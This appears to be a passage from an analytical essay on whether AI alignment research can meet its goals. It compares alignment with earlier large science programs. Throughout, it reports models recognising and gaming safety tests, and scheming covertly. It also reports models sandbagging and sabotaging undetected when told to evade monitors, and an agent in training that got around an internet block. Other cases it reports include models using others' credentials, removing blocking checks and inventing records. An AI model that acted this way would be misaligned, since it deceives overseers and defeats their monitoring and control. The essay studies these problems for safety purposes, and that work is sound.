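OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* (2026), "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." The company uses fixed sets of tests, monitors models during training and use, and runs AI auditors that search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) that the auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user.

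All of this gets harder when models can recognise a test, and capability training appears to make them better at it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that, over a stage of training with no safety work, the o3 model went from identifying alignment tests as such in its written reasoning in 2% of cases to doing so in 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

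To see why this matters, suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound model passes a test 95% of the time, while a flawed one passes 20% of the time unless it recognises the test, in which case it also passes 95% of the time.

| How often a flawed model recognises the test | How often it passes | Chance that a model that passes is sound | Chance that a model that fails is flawed |
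|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 83% | 94% |
| 80% of the time | 80% | 54% | 80% |

If models often recognize tests, a pass raises the chance that a model is sound only from 50% to 54%, but a failure is still strong evidence that it is not. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore rests on firmer evidence than a decision to release a model that passed.

A training experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI had this problem. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the training cut o3's rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests. The share of cases in which the model wrote that it was in a test also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers think this probably explains part of the improvement. These figures count only cases in which the model put that recognition into words, so it may explain more of the twelve-point fall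 than a two-point rise suggests.

The arithmetic above assumes that a flawed model behaves better when it recognises a test. The most careful comparison so far, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found the opposite. It compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in similar real work. One test checked whether a model respected warnings it came across during a task. Infobae reports that the models respected them 10 to 37 percentage points less often in this test than in real use, although they recognised the test in more than half of cases.

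The models' results depended on what they thought the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions.

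The evidence is limited to six models and a rough matching of tests to real tasks. But if the finding is right, when a model recognizes a test, its score depends on what it believes the tester wants. The score could make the model look either safer or less safe than it is, so a developer can't correct the error by subtracting a constant.

Researchers can check some of this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Its system card calls the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The new model had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately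 do badly on a test, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being caught.

OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of secret messages in the reasoning, and it still considers Astra better aligned than Sol. Both conclusions could be right, but a monitor that depends on written reasoning will raise fewer flags if the model misbehaves less and also if it writes less down, which weakens the evidence that Astra is better aligned.

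This has already happened with o3. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3 reasoned about oversight or grading in 54.9% of runs late in its capability training and falsified the log in 95.2%. For the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave part of its reasoning unwritten. The three older programs never faced this kind of doubt, because the things they measured, such as a DNA sequence, don't change when they are inspected.

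### Money, substitutes and a changing object of study

Funding is hard to score because few alignment programs have published a budget that could be compared with what they received. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team computing power, but according to press accounts the team did not get it. Funding still matters even though an automated researcher now costs $4 an hour, because the agents need models to train and processors to run them on. The companies are rich, but a company's wealth doesn't predict how much it will spend on alignment.

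Alignment research has several routes to the same end. If behavioural tests become unreliable, developers can read the chain of thought, and if that fails they can try to examine the model's internals. OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. But these routes may fail together, as ERDA's tokamak and mirror did because they shared a budget. Alignment's routes share a different weakness, since a model that reasons well about how people are checking it may undermine tests, monitors and simulations together. Interpretability seems the least exposed, because it doesn't depend on what the model discloses, but it is also the least developed.

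The goal is the least stable of the eight features. Its wording hardly changes, but the models researchers study change every few months. The human genome was the same in 2003 as in 1990, and deuterium behaves as it did in 1976. Chips changed, but chipmakers designed each change and could measure it. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* relays OpenAI's warning that the reasons to trust one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Tests also go out of date, because newer models may detect that a test environment is artificial when earlier models did not.

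Sometimes the design changes as well. Astra uses looped Transformers, in which the model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces any text, so more of the reasoning can happen where nobody can read it. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

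That proposal resembles the chip roadmap, but the incentives are less favourable. If a less readable design is more efficient, an AI company gains by adopting it even if none of its rivals do. In that respect, the proposed standard is closer to the 450-millimetre wafer, which firms declined to build because it would have benefited the industry but not them.

### A deadline set by capability progress

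The most important difference from all three programs is that the deadline for alignment research depends on how fast AI capabilities advance, which is one reason so many alignment agendas have no dates.

Faster alignment research may not help, because the same AI tools also speed up capability research. Suppose that alignment needs six more years at today's pace and dangerous capability is eight years away, which leaves a margin of two years. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, they will take three and four years, and the margin will shrink to one year. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but speeds up alignment research by only 50%, both will take four years and there will be no margin, even though alignment will finish two years earlier than originally planned.

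Chen and colleagues list such an imbalance among the ways that automated alignment could fail. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour, but harder failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. Feedback on capability is easier to get. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports, in *AI #194*, a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the finding is confirmed, it may be another reason that AI speeds up capability research more than alignment research.

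The speed-up may be close. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #193*, Anthropic warned in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had already raised the question in April of how alignment could keep up. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, so the warning is not quite a forecast. It would still be strange for genome or chip planners to write such a warning about their own fields.

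Delays would also do more harm in alignment research than in fusion or genomics. Fusion has missed its dates by decades, and the world has used other sources of energy in the meantime. If the genome project had finished in 2008, biologists would have had their data three years late. But if developers deploy a system that has the wrong aims and can resist correction, an alignment method that arrives the following year may be of no use. This part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on how pessimistic one is about the research itself.

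The first of two good objections is that lateness has not been catastrophic so far. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. People can correct many failures after the fact and may be able to keep doing so for some time.

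Second, developers can postpone the deadline. OpenAI responded to that incident by halting training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better precautions, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same month. ERDA's planners had no comparable way to gain time. But a pause by one company delays only that company's models. By mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, so the pause gained little time, if any.

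### One goal scored on all eight features

Anthropic's interpretability goal, to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, makes a useful test case because its date is still ahead.

| Feature | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A working method at the start | Partly | Teams had found some deliberately planted flaws |
| An agreed, measurable test | No | Nobody knows how many problems there are, so nobody can say what "most" means |
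| Work made of many repeated units | Partly | A model has millions of features to examine, but examining more of them may not reveal a given flaw |
| Short trials | Yes | Researchers can plant a flaw and look for it without waiting for a new model |
| Funding delivered as planned | Unknown | The goal had no budget |
| Rewards for each intermediate step | Yes | Anthropic already uses the methods to assess new models |
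| Substitutes when one route fails | Partly | Behavioural tests and written reasoning exist, but both are becoming less reliable |
| A goal that stays fixed | No | Each new model has different internals |

Alignment research partly has the two features with the best record, a working method and repeated units. That record suggests it will produce useful tools by the end of 2027, but not ones that reliably catch most problems. This is a guess based on seven programs, none of which studied anything like a language model. The strongest reason to doubt it is that AI agents could now do much of the searching, which might make the work far more repetitive and much cheaper than when Amodei set the goal.

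As the goal stands, Anthropic could announce in 2027 that it had succeeded, and no outsider could disprove it. It would help if an independent group planted 100 different flaws in that year's models and Anthropic's team submitted its findings before learning what the flaws were, with false alarms counted against it. "Most" would then mean at least 51. The score for a measurable test would rise only to "partly", because the flaws would be planted rather than naturally occurring, and the score for a working method would not change.
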